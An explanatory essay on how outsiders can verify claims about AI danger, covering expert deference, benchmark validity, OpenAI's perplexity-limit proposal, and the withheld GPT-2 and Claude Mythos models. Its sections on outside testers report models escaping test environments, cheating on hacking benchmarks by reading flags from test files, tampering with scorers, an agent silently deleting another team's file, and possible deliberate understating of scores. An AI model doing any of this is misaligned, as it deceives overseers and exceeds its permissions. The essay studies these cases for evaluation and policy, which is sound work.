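# Checking public claims about AI danger: what outsiders can verify and how unverifiable warnings affect policy

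## What it takes to check a claim about AI danger

AI companies, researchers and officials often make public claims about the dangers of artificial intelligence. These claims may concern what a particular model can do, an accident that has happened, or a predicted catastrophe. Other people, sometimes at the same companies, claim that the technology is safe. Voters and legislators have to respond, mostly without having seen the evidence. Outsiders can test some of these claims but not many others, because a company keeps the model, data or method private, or because the event in question has not happened.

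In an August 2026 editorial in *Science*, *Who checks what AI can do?*, the computer security researcher Thorsten Holz wrote that the most important findings about frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) are also the hardest to verify. Much of the information about these models, including pre-release test results, stays inside the companies that build them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had just disclosed that some of their research models had reached beyond their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. Holz credited the companies for reporting this, but added that outsiders had no way to discover, reproduce or verify what had happened.

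Jake Taylor's *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026) compares those disclosures with news from the same summer that an OpenAI system had produced new mathematical results, with proofs that other people could check. A mathematician who distrusts OpenAI can check a proof line by line without relying on the company's honesty, but a company's report of a security incident gives outsiders nothing comparable to check. Taylor, who runs the company Axiomatic AI, wants public, standardised testing tools to close this gap.

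Independent verification means having a claim confirmed by someone who neither made it nor relies on its maker for the evidence. It requires four things.

1. Precision: the claim is definite enough to be wrong. "This model is dangerous" fits almost any course of events.
2. Access: the checker can get at the evidence, which may be the model itself, the test questions, the computer logs or the people who were in the room.
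3. Skill: the checker knows how to read that evidence, and the tools for doing so exist. They may not. Osborne and Barez (2026), in *Flying blind into the AI age*, wrote of an urgent need for better ways to measure the safety of advanced AI.
4. Independence: the checker has no stake in the answer, and the claim's maker does not control what the checker sees.

A claim that meets the conditions of precision and access is a checkable claim, whether or not anyone has got round to checking it.

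### Four invented claims

Suppose a company announces that its new model correctly answers 82% of the questions on a chemistry benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The number is precise, and if the questions are public and the company sells access to the model, anyone with some programming skill and a modest budget can rerun the test without asking permission. Rerunning it can confirm the score, but not the further claim that the score indicates danger. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, also describes problems with benchmarks themselves, including models reaching the top of the scale and people gaming the tests.

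A second company says it will not release a model because the model can break into most corporate networks. The company could define "most corporate networks" precisely, and plenty of people have the skill to test the claim, but they lack access to the model. Withholding the model, which the claim is meant to justify, also prevents outsiders from checking the claim. The company can invite a few outsiders to test the model, but they are less independent if the company chooses them and sets their terms.

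A company might report that during an internal test in March its model copied itself to another server before staff shut it down. The claim is precise and concerns a past event, so there are logs, but the company owns them. An outsider cannot simply rerun the test either, because a model's behaviour varies from run to run and depends on its instructions, its tools and which safeguards staff had switched on. Even a truthful account may leave out how many runs passed without this behaviour. An incident that reaches another organisation's computers is easier to check, because that organisation has its own records.

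Finally, a well-known scientist puts the chance that AI will kill nearly everyone by 2050 at one in ten. Neither outcome would refute this estimate, despite its apparent precision. If 2050 passes without the catastrophe, that is the result the scientist considered more likely. The decisive evidence does not exist yet, and no one has a track record showing that they can forecast human extinction. Opening company files might settle the claims about the withheld model and the copied server, but it would help much less in checking this forecast.

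### Judging the speaker

Most people lack the skill to check any of these claims except the benchmark score, and many could not check even that. People are commonly in this position. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig listed things he believed without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer. He admitted that he lacked the mathematics even to read the books that supported his belief about relativity physics. A layperson in this position has not done the inquiry, may never be able to, cannot judge how well someone else did it, and may not understand the result.

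Hardwig thought such beliefs could still be rational if person B has good reasons to believe that person A has good reasons to believe the proposition. B's evidence is about A and adds nothing to the case for the proposition itself. Philosophers call this reliance epistemic dependence. Hardwig argued that people who tried to avoid it entirely would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs, and that experts rely on it too. His example was a particle physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how the team had arrived at a given number in it.

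Hardwig allowed one important exception. A layperson may reasonably refuse to defer to an expert they believe is biased, lying or covering for colleagues. He wrote that such suspicions matter less among peers, who can test each other's arguments and detect bias. That safeguard is weak or missing when a company keeps its evidence private. A professor of computer security has the skill to assess a report of a dangerous model, but without the model or the logs she is in roughly the same position as a layperson. Hardwig also held that a chain of trust must end with somebody who has the evidence. Here it ends with the company's staff, so the case for deferring to them is weaker than the case for deferring to physicists about relativity.

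Experts on AI danger also disagree with one another. Hardwig held that if the best experts are divided, the layperson should suspend belief or admit to choosing on non-rational grounds. Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, was a little more hopeful. He argued that a novice who lacks an expert's reasons may still have other kinds of reasons to think one expert's case is better than a rival's. Goldman listed five sources of such reasons: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals of the experts by third parties (including credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

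The arguments are hard to use directly, because most of their premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that a novice cannot tell whether they are true. A novice can notice when one side answers every objection and the other does not. Goldman counts this as some evidence of greater expertise, but warns that skilled debaters and coached witnesses can imitate it. Secrecy makes this evidence even less reliable, because a critic cannot rebut test results that the company has not published, so the company may appear to be winning whether or not it is right.

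Counting heads is riskier than it looks, and Goldman shows why with probability theory. Let H be the hypothesis that a warning is true, and let X and Y stand for two experts' endorsements of it. The weight of an endorsement is the probability of getting it if H is true, divided by the probability of getting it if H is false. For two endorsements the weights multiply:

P(X and Y | H) / P(X and Y | not H) = (P(X | H) / P(X | not H)) × (P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H))

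Suppose an expert would endorse a true warning with probability 0.8 and a false one with probability 0.2. The endorsement is four times as likely if the warning is true, so it moves a listener from even odds to 80%. If a second, equally reliable expert has studied the matter separately and also endorses the warning, the ratio rises to 16 and the listener reaches about 94%. But if the second expert goes along with the first nine times in ten, whether the warning is true or false, the second endorsement adds no evidence and the listener stays at 80%. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector. Likewise, a hundred signatures on an open letter add little if all the signatories are relying on the same company's report.

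Credentials have a related weakness. According to Goldman, people who award a degree or professional licence certify that the holder has mastered the methods and accepts the basic facts that they themselves accept, so credentials don't guard against a mistake the whole field shares.

Interests are often the easiest thing for a novice to find out. Goldman cites a study of research reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. But both parties to a dispute often have interests, and a bias shared by a whole discipline is hard for outsiders to see. Goldman mentions research communities that exaggerate the strength of their findings to win funds. With AI, it can be unclear whether a company gains or loses by calling its own model dangerous, because the warning may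 attract both customers who want a powerful product and regulators.

Goldman thought track records might be the best of the five sources. People today cannot tell whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will know, and can then credit whoever predicted it. However, novices seldom have access to the record. Jurors, for example, cannot research the expert witnesses. An AI forecaster can build a record on questions that resolve within a year or two, such as when models will pass a certain test, but it is uncertain how far success on those questions carries over to forecasts of catastrophe.

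Some philosophers think Goldman's project is a mistake. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a later reply, accepts that novices do badly when they try to settle the issue themselves, but questions whether assessing the experts reliably leads them to a better justified judgement. That objection seems too strong when one side has a long public record and the other has none, but it is fair for most disputes over AI, where there is also little evidence about the speakers.

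### Precautions that nobody can judge afterwards

Economists have studied a similar problem in car repair and medicine. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) introduced the idea of credence goods, whose quality a buyer cannot judge even after using them. For example, when a car runs again after a mechanic replaces a part, the owner can see that the repair was sufficient, but not whether it was necessary, a distinction drawn in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods* (Chiu and Karni, 2020). That paper argues that the problem arises because the seller knows more than the buyer and both diagnoses the fault and sells the repair.

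The temptation appears to have real effects. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) cites a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. The paper also describes defences against the temptation. Drivers ask the mechanic for the replaced part, and many countries separate doctors from pharmacies so that the person who prescribes a drug does not profit from selling it.

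A developer that warns about its own model and then supplies the precaution is somewhat like a mechanic who diagnoses a fault and then sells the repair. If the developer withholds the model and no wave of break-ins follows, the public can't tell whether the precaution worked or there was nothing to prevent. Too little precaution does eventually show, just as a badly repaired car breaks down again, but if the disaster is large enough, people learn this too late for it to be of use.

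The comparison is imperfect because the seller in the economists' models profits from unnecessary work, and it is much less obvious that an AI company profits from an unnecessary warning. Dishonesty is also not inevitable in theory. Chiu and Karni find no fraud-free equilibrium in their model, but Dulleck and Kerschbamer find that competition can keep experts honest under certain conditions. One of these is that the customer can verify what the seller did or hold the seller liable for doing too little. Third-party evaluators, which are organisations outside the developer that test its models or review its safety claims, try to supply the missing verification by auditing AI companies.

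### Two reasons for secrecy

Companies sometimes have a good reason to withhold evidence. Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. For example, publishing the details of an unrepaired flaw in widely used software would let readers confirm the flaw but also let criminals exploit it. Companies also withhold some information for commercial reasons. They may not want rivals to copy a training method or customers to worry about a test result.

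Outsiders can't tell which of the two reasons is keeping a company silent. Often both apply to the same document, and the company itself may not have worked out which matters more. It also can't easily prove that information is hazardous without showing it to somebody.

Outsiders can't be confident about a company's motives for withholding information, but they have partial clues. Usually only particular details are dangerous to publish, and often only for a limited time. Once users have installed the fix for a software flaw, the details are much less useful to an attacker, and a company that still won't publish them needs some other explanation. The danger of revealing how an attack works is also a poor reason for withholding how many tests the company ran, or how many of them failed.

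### Claims of safety, and claims that may be true anyway

Reassurances must meet the same four conditions to be checkable. For example, to check the statement that a new model "poses no serious risk" of helping someone build a weapon, outsiders need a definition of "serious". The evidence is usually in the system card, where the developer reports its tests of the model and its judgement of the risks, so the developer has chosen what outsiders see. Reading the card takes specialist skill, and the developer wants to sell the model. Nobody can yet check a forecast that AI will never threaten humanity, or a forecast that it will.

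It is in one respect harder to establish that a model is safe than that it is dangerous, because a single working demonstration shows that a model can do something, while failed attempts show only that particular testers did not get it to with the methods and time they had. People who dismiss a warning as marketing are also making a claim about the company's motives, and they rarely have better access to the evidence than anyone else.

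A claim that outsiders cannot verify may still be true, just as a software flaw is real even if only one company knows about it. By Goldman's arithmetic, if a company would issue the same warning whether or not its model was dangerous, the warning has a ratio of 1, and the listener should be exactly as worried as before. The warning would count against the danger only if the company were more likely to issue it when the model was harmless. Legislators may have to act before the claim can be verified. They face what policy writers call the evidence dilemma, the choice between acting on a risk before the evidence is firm and waiting until it may be too late. They cannot avoid this choice by suspending belief, because leaving the law unchanged is also a decision.

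## Benchmark scores: the claims that outsiders can test

Outsiders can settle a claim about a benchmark score if they have access to the tasks, the scoring rule and the model. They have to run the test the same way, though, because small differences can change the score. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), which announced the company's best model at the time, reports a score of 74.9% on a set of programming tasks. According to its notes, OpenAI ran a fixed subset of 477 tasks, and readers should not compare maths scores from models that could use tools with scores from models that could not. Somebody who ran a different set of tasks, or gave the model tools, would probably get a different score, but that would not show that OpenAI's was wrong.

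### How far a GPQA score reaches

GPQA, the Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A benchmark, has 448 science questions, of which experts with PhDs answer only 65% correctly. In *Validating Claims About AI*, a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) use GPQA to show how companies base sweeping claims on a narrow test.

A test can directly measure things such as accuracy at arithmetic, but not abstract qualities such as intelligence, which are called constructs. Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures the construct that people use it to measure. This validity depends on the claim as well as the test. High arithmetic scores are strong evidence that a model could serve as a calculator, but weak evidence that it is intelligent.

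A score of 88% on GPQA means that a model answered 88% of that test's questions correctly. Salaudeen and colleagues think it also mostly supports a slightly wider claim, that the model can accurately answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, because experts curated the questions and good results on them carry over to other graduate-level assessments.

Saying that the model can answer graduate-level questions across the sciences is a bigger step. GPQA has no questions on medicine or engineering. It is also multiple-choice, so a model that couldn't work out an answer might still recognise it or rule out the alternatives. Salaudeen and colleagues want tests with more subjects and open-ended questions before accepting this claim.

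A GPQA score gives little support to the claim that a model reasons like a graduate student. To support that claim, they write, the benchmark would have to cover several kinds of reasoning, agree with established tests of reasoning, and predict performance outside science, for instance on logic puzzles or in philosophy. Graduate students also choose problems and notice when a result looks wrong, and GPQA tests neither skill.

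OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5 includes both a testable score and a much vaguer claim about intelligence. It reports that the "pro" version scored 88.4% on GPQA, and elsewhere compares using GPT-5 to chatting with a friend who has "PhD‑level intelligence". OpenAI does not derive the phrase from the score, but many readers will have connected them.

GPQA is poor evidence that models reason very well, but its flaws don't show that models reason badly. By late 2026, models were resolving open problems in mathematics, which is much better evidence of strong reasoning.

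### FrontierMath and the o3 score

Public benchmark questions spread across the internet and end up in the text that companies train their models on, so a high score may reflect memorization. The research group Epoch AI tried to avoid this with FrontierMath, a benchmark of original and very hard mathematics problems that it released in 2024 and kept almost entirely private. A computer could mark the answers, but outsiders could not run the test themselves and had to trust Epoch.

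On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced that its unreleased model o3 had solved just over 25% of the problems. No earlier model had scored above about 2%. At the same time, Epoch disclosed in a revised version of its paper that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. In January 2025 Epoch acknowledged that OpenAI also had access to a large share of the problems and solutions, under a verbal agreement not to train on them. Epoch's contract had stopped it from revealing the arrangement earlier, and several of the mathematicians who had written problems had not known about it. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, said he personally believed the score but Epoch could not vouch for it until it ran its own test.

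OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. Epoch tested it and got about 10%.

A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. Epoch noted that OpenAI might have used an older version of the benchmark with 180 problems, while Epoch used 290. If each set were a random sample of similar problems, the usual margin of error would be about six percentage points on OpenAI's score and between three and four on Epoch's. But the sets may have differed in difficulty, and Epoch also suggested that OpenAI had given the model more computing time or better supporting software. The o3 available to customers was also not quite the same model OpenAI had tested in December.

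So OpenAI's figure may well have been accurate for the system that OpenAI ran. Epoch measured how well the product did, and outsiders still had to take the 25% on trust. Epoch deserves some credit for publishing a score less than half as high as the one its funder had announced. It could have persuaded people of its independence more easily if it had disclosed the funding at the start.

Both numbers are now out of date as measures of what AI can do in mathematics, but who holds the questions is still a problem.

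### Outside testers, and models that cheat

Most public data on the safety of AI models still comes from the developers' own tests, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. On 1 December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched a public alternative, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which covers 17 benchmarks and has reports on 78 models. The company writes the tests, runs new models on them and says it publishes every result.

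*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a benchmark that measures how often AI agents (models that carry out computer tasks on their own) cheat on ordinary work. It has 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, with five repeats of each variant. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Cheating here includes both tampering with the scorer and crossing boundaries the agent should have respected. In one example, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. A person who did that might be careless rather than dishonest, so anyone quoting the percentages should know that "cheating" here covers more than dishonesty.

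Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data, as Epoch did. Readers therefore cannot rerun the tests and have to rely on Gray Swan, where before they would have relied on OpenAI or Google. This is still an improvement, because one outside body gives many companies' models the same tasks and has less reason, though still some, to flatter any of them. One entry, a version of the model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, carries Gray Swan's name, so the company seems to be grading at least one of its own products.

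Models also cheat on the benchmarks that are supposed to measure their skill. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports on 22 frontier models tested on 23 hacking tasks. Each task hides a short string of text, called a flag, and a model passes by finding it. The models passed 41.5% of the time on average. An audit of the transcripts found cheating in 37.1% of the passes, and without those the average fell to 26.1%. Some models had searched the internet for published solutions, and others had read the flag from the files that ran the test. Telling the models not to cheat, with a list of forbidden behaviours and a threat of automatic failure, cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%.

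An outsider who repeated this benchmark and only counted passes would get about 41.5% and confirm a misleading number. To find the problem, they would need to get the transcripts and read them closely. Earlier audits had found much less cheating. The US standards agency NIST, for example, reported it in 0.3% of the logs it examined from a hacking benchmark. The difference may be due partly to the models and partly to how hard people looked. The UK's AI Security Institute found that all five models it checked tried to cheat on hacking tests, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

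It's unclear whether this should raise or lower anyone's estimate of the danger. The inflated scores overstate how well the models do the hacking tasks, but a model that breaks into its own testing system has shown some hacking ability of a kind the task wasn't designed to measure. Scores can also be too low. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that models have become more likely to tell a test from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release.

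### Perplexity as a limit on AI

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI developers should use a quantity called perplexity to compare their models and set shared safety standards (Pachocki, 2026). Developers would agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross the first limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a specified milestone. On 30 November OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman took up the idea in their own essay, calling for limits on how far AI may exceed human ability.

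Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. During pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the model learns to guess the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. To test it, researchers show it text it has not seen and record the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. If there are N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

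and perplexity is e raised to that power. Researchers also call the log-perplexity the loss, and lower is better.

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose a model gives "really" a probability of 1/2 after "I", then gives "like" 1/4 and "chocolate" 1/8. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08. Their average, the loss, is 1.39, which gives a perplexity of 4. This is like choosing among four equally likely words each time. A better model might give the three words probabilities of 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4, for a loss of 0.92 and a perplexity of about 2.5.

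On OpenAI's test, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Pachocki writes that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and he expects further transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68. These losses can be converted into the typical probability (strictly, the geometric mean) that a model gives the right token. That probability was 37% for GPT-3.5 and 47% for the model that produced the mathematics results, and it would be about 50% in the range where Pachocki expects further capabilities.

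These figures are precise, but outsiders can't check them. The test text is OpenAI's internal code, which the company rightly keeps out of training, since a model that had seen it could remember it. Outsiders would also need the models as they were just after pretraining, but OpenAI's customers get them only after further training. Publishing the code would help only until it turned up in somebody's training data. An evaluator working inside the company could run the test, but The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) notes that Altman and Brockman name no outside verifier or government overseer in their essay.

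People outside OpenAI can still analyse the numbers it has published, as METR, a third-party evaluator, did within two days. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the figures for 13 models, with a break in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the earlier pace and less than five months at the later one.

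Anyone can redo METR's arithmetic, but every point on the chart came from OpenAI, so METR has not independently verified the acceleration. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi (2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement. thezvi doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small. Another concern is that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and may not have corrected for this.

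How text is split into tokens matters because the score is an average per token. If a model gives a word a probability of 1/4 and the word is a single token, its loss is 1.39. If another company's system splits the same word into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1/2, the word is equally likely, but the loss per token is only 0.69. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI does, so a naive comparison would put Anthropic's models closer to any fixed limit. OpenAI staff replied that adjusting for this would not be hard, and they are probably right about the tokens.

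Adjusting for tokens would not make the companies' results comparable, because each company tests on different text. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, raised this problem on 4 December, when he published Anthropic's loss curve. Anthropic and OpenAI each measure loss on their own codebase, and one company's code may be more predictable than the other's. For two companies to share a limit, somebody would have to test both companies' models on the same secret text.

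Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but objects that it leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the developer rewards a model for good results at tasks such as writing code or solving science problems. The Rupture Brief cites Kaplan's figures for two OpenAI models: GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss near 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on an index of general capability. On thezvi's reading of OpenAI's chart, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 also differ little in loss, although GPT-5.2 came out almost three years later and was far more capable. Kaplan also warns that a cap on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous.

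OpenAI's own figures support Kaplan's point about reinforcement learning, so readers don't have to take his word for it, even though he works for a competitor. His point doesn't rule out the proposal, because Pachocki asked for limits based on perplexity "and other measurements". Ajeya Cotra, who helped produce METR's calculation, called perplexity a natural metric to track and to base limits on. To follow a single company's progress, it may be enough for that company to measure the same way every time.

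Companies normally want good scores, so outsiders watch for inflation. Under a cap on capability, a company close to the limit would want its model to look worse than it is, so outsiders would have to watch for scores that understate its abilities. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, thought it would surely be easy to raise a model's perplexity while barely hurting the abilities anyone cares about. Davidmanheim agreed that a company could do this if it deliberately sabotaged the score, but thought most other measures would be even easier to game.

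Even an honestly reported score can rank models in the wrong order. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, a 2026 paper on the mathematics of perplexity, finds that the model with the lower perplexity is not always the more accurate one, because perplexity also depends on the model's confidence. For example, two models might each predict ten tokens that have two possible values. The first model always gives the right value a probability of 0.51, so its best guess is right every time, and its average loss is 0.67. The second gives the right value a probability of 0.9 on eight tokens and 0.3 on the other two. It guesses wrong twice, but its average loss is only 0.33, so it has the lower perplexity.

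### From a score to a danger

Pachocki acknowledges that he does not know which capabilities will appear at a loss of 0.70. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that AI may destroy humanity, responded to OpenAI's chart by saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which points on it. A limit at 0.70 would therefore be a precaution against something unknown. That may be a sensible reason to have one, but nobody could tell from a model's loss that the model was dangerous.

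Tests that look directly for harmful behaviour come closer to measuring danger, but they still do not measure the risk of catastrophe. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, repeats the inference in the title, which many people will draw from Gray Swan's cheating figures. There is some evidence for it. InternetUA mentions an Anthropic study from August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways. But that study concerned what models learn in training, and it does not show how often an agent that deletes a colleague's file would do something catastrophic.

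Gray Swan also measures how often an attacker can get a model to help with chemical weapons. For GPT-6.2 Astra, one attempt has a 1.4% chance of success. If attempts were independent, someone who made 50 of them would have a chance of 1 − 0.986⁵⁰, or about 51%, of succeeding at least once. The test does not measure whether the company would ban the account long before the fiftieth try, whether the help would be correct, or whether the attacker would have the materials and skill they would still need. The hacking scores of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and tests on biological weapons have similar limits, and companies have used both to justify warnings.

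Salaudeen and colleagues note that the EU AI Act already uses benchmark performance to classify models by risk. They warn that benchmarks that do not measure what matters for safety could create a false sense of security about unsafe systems or lead to needless restrictions on safe ones.

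## Two models described as too dangerous to release: GPT-2 and Claude Mythos Preview

OpenAI withheld its model GPT-2 in 2019 because it feared misuse, and Anthropic did the same with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Both companies gave outsiders something in place of the model. OpenAI later released GPT-2 in full, and Anthropic released a model of the same class as Mythos Preview, so there is now some evidence to compare with the original warnings.

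### GPT-2 and the staged release

GPT-2 was a language model that OpenAI trained on 40 gigabytes of internet text. It could write coherent paragraphs, which was unusual then. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 but did not release the trained model, citing "concerns about malicious applications of the technology", according to ADTmag's *OpenAI Releases Update of GPT-2 Unsupervised Language Model* (2019). The company feared that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media. The press shortened this to "too dangerous", as in The Verge's headline *OpenAI has published the text-generating AI it said was too dangerous* (2019).

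OpenAI then released the model in stages, starting with the version that had the fewest parameters, the adjustable values that a model learns in training. That version, with 124 million, came out in February, followed by versions with 355 million in May and 774 million on 20 August, according to OpenAI's *GPT-2* (2019). The full version, with 1.5 billion, came out on 5 November.

Larger versions tended to write more reliably, so OpenAI worried more about their misuse. VentureBeat quotes OpenAI's researchers as saying that the delays would "allow time for risk analyses" and let them learn from the smaller versions. OpenAI also gave outside researchers early access through partnerships, which it described in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019). In August, OpenAI said it planned to release the largest version within a few months, unless a partner's findings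 or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version changed its mind.

Releasing GPT-2 in stages was more useful to outsiders than refusing to release it, because they could study the smaller versions and estimate what the largest would add. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of ten. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07 and the 774-million version 6.72. The full version, about twice the size of the 774-million one, scored only slightly higher, at 6.91.

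Withholding the model also didn't keep others from building one. In August 2019 Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent master's graduates of Brown University, published their own version of the full-size model. They estimated the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing. OpenAI acknowledged that by November other groups had released language models larger than GPT-2. It still finished its staged release, to give other developers a test case.

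When it released the full model, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". According to Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019), it also reported that people found the model's text convincing and that someone could adapt the model for misuse. The finding about observed misuse is weaker than it sounds, because it covered nine months in which OpenAI had released only the smaller versions, and because a fake news story doesn't identify the software that wrote it.

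Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, answered that the field would need examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one. By Clark's account, the release was partly practice for handling such research, which can be worthwhile even if the model is harmless. But most people who read that GPT-2 was too dangerous to share would not have understood the release as practice.

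### What Anthropic claimed about Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it said could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that within a few weeks the model had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are security flaws unknown to the software's developers. It said that many were critical and that they included flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic warned that if such abilities spread, the consequences for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe".

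Anthropic did not plan to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available. It gave access to companies including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers found them. Anthropic called this programme Project Glasswing and committed up to $100 million in free use of the model.

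Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave more technical detail in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*. Over 99% of the flaws were still unrepaired, so Anthropic would not describe them, a standard case of an information hazard. Carlini and colleagues admitted that the policy "makes some of our claims difficult to verify".

On the first day, the best evidence outsiders could examine was a handful of flaws that developers had already repaired. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years, and another had been in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, for 16 years. Anyone with the skill could read the old code and the fix and confirm that these flaws had been real. They couldn't tell from the code how much help the model had needed or how often it had failed. Anthropic gave some of this context for OpenBSD, reporting that about a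 thousand runs, costing under $20,000 in total, had turned up the flaw and several dozen other findings.

Anthropic also published a system card of more than 240 pages. *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a critical post on the security blog flyingpenguin, reports that the card contains no count of zero-day vulnerabilities and that the word "thousands" appears in it only once, about something else. The headline figure of "thousands" came from Anthropic's announcement and blog post.

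The partners had used the model, and their statements about it were favourable. But Anthropic had chosen them, was paying for their use of the model, and at first limited what they could share about the flaws they found. Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting* describes how Anthropic later relaxed those limits.

### Hash commitments

Anthropic also published hash commitments, which are digital fingerprints of secret documents. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. The same file always produces the same string, and changing a single comma produces a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody can in practice work out an unknown document from its string or make a second document that produces the same string.

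1. Staff wrote up a flaw, or a program demonstrating it, and kept the file secret.
2. They ran the file through a hash function called SHA-3 and published the resulting string of 56 characters.
3. They reported the flaw privately to the software's developers, who needed time to repair it.
4. Anthropic promised to publish the file once that process was over, at most 135 days after the report.
5. Anyone can then run the published file through SHA-3. If the result matches the string from April, Anthropic had exactly that file in April.

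The match proves only that the file is old and unaltered. Anthropic said in a footnote to its post that a commitment does not prove anything about the files' contents, and that they "could be empty". On 7 April, the strings therefore gave readers almost no reason to believe the claim, but they made it harder for Anthropic to escape embarrassment later if the files turned out to be trivial or never appeared.

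The post had 15 strings, but some flaws had two, one for a report and one for a demonstration, so the strings covered about a dozen findings. Even if all of those findings are confirmed, they would not show that there were thousands.

Anthropic later set up a much larger public ledger of commitments, which had 7,349 entries by 2 November 2026. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company never removes a hash, even if it withdraws the finding. Otherwise, a company could commit to many doubtful findings and quietly drop the ones that failed. The dates are less reliable, because the "date committed" comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the hash first appeared on the page (Anthropic, 2026). A sceptic should count from the first day somebody outside the company could have saved a copy.

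### Objections from Khlaaf and Marcus

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objected that Anthropic had not compared the model with existing automated security tools or said how often it raised false alarms. In remarks republished by the AI Now Institute, she said that refusing even a limited release for independent evaluation "simply obscures experts' abilities to independently validate their claims". The same article quotes another expert, Henry Ajder, who thought the claims looked substantial and did not see the announcement as theatre.

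The answers to both of Khlaaf's questions affect how dangerous the model is. If older tools would have found the same flaws, attackers gain little from the new model. If the model reports many false flaws for each real one, attackers need experts to tell them apart. Schneier similarly complained in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* that Anthropic had shown "a highlight reel of spectacular successes", and that nobody could judge the model without seeing the rest of its results.

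The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic* that the announcement was overblown. He said Anthropic had tested the model with sandboxing, an important protection, switched off. He added that freely downloadable models could already do a fair amount of what Mythos did, at least in a simplified setting, and that Mythos was only incrementally better than other recent models.

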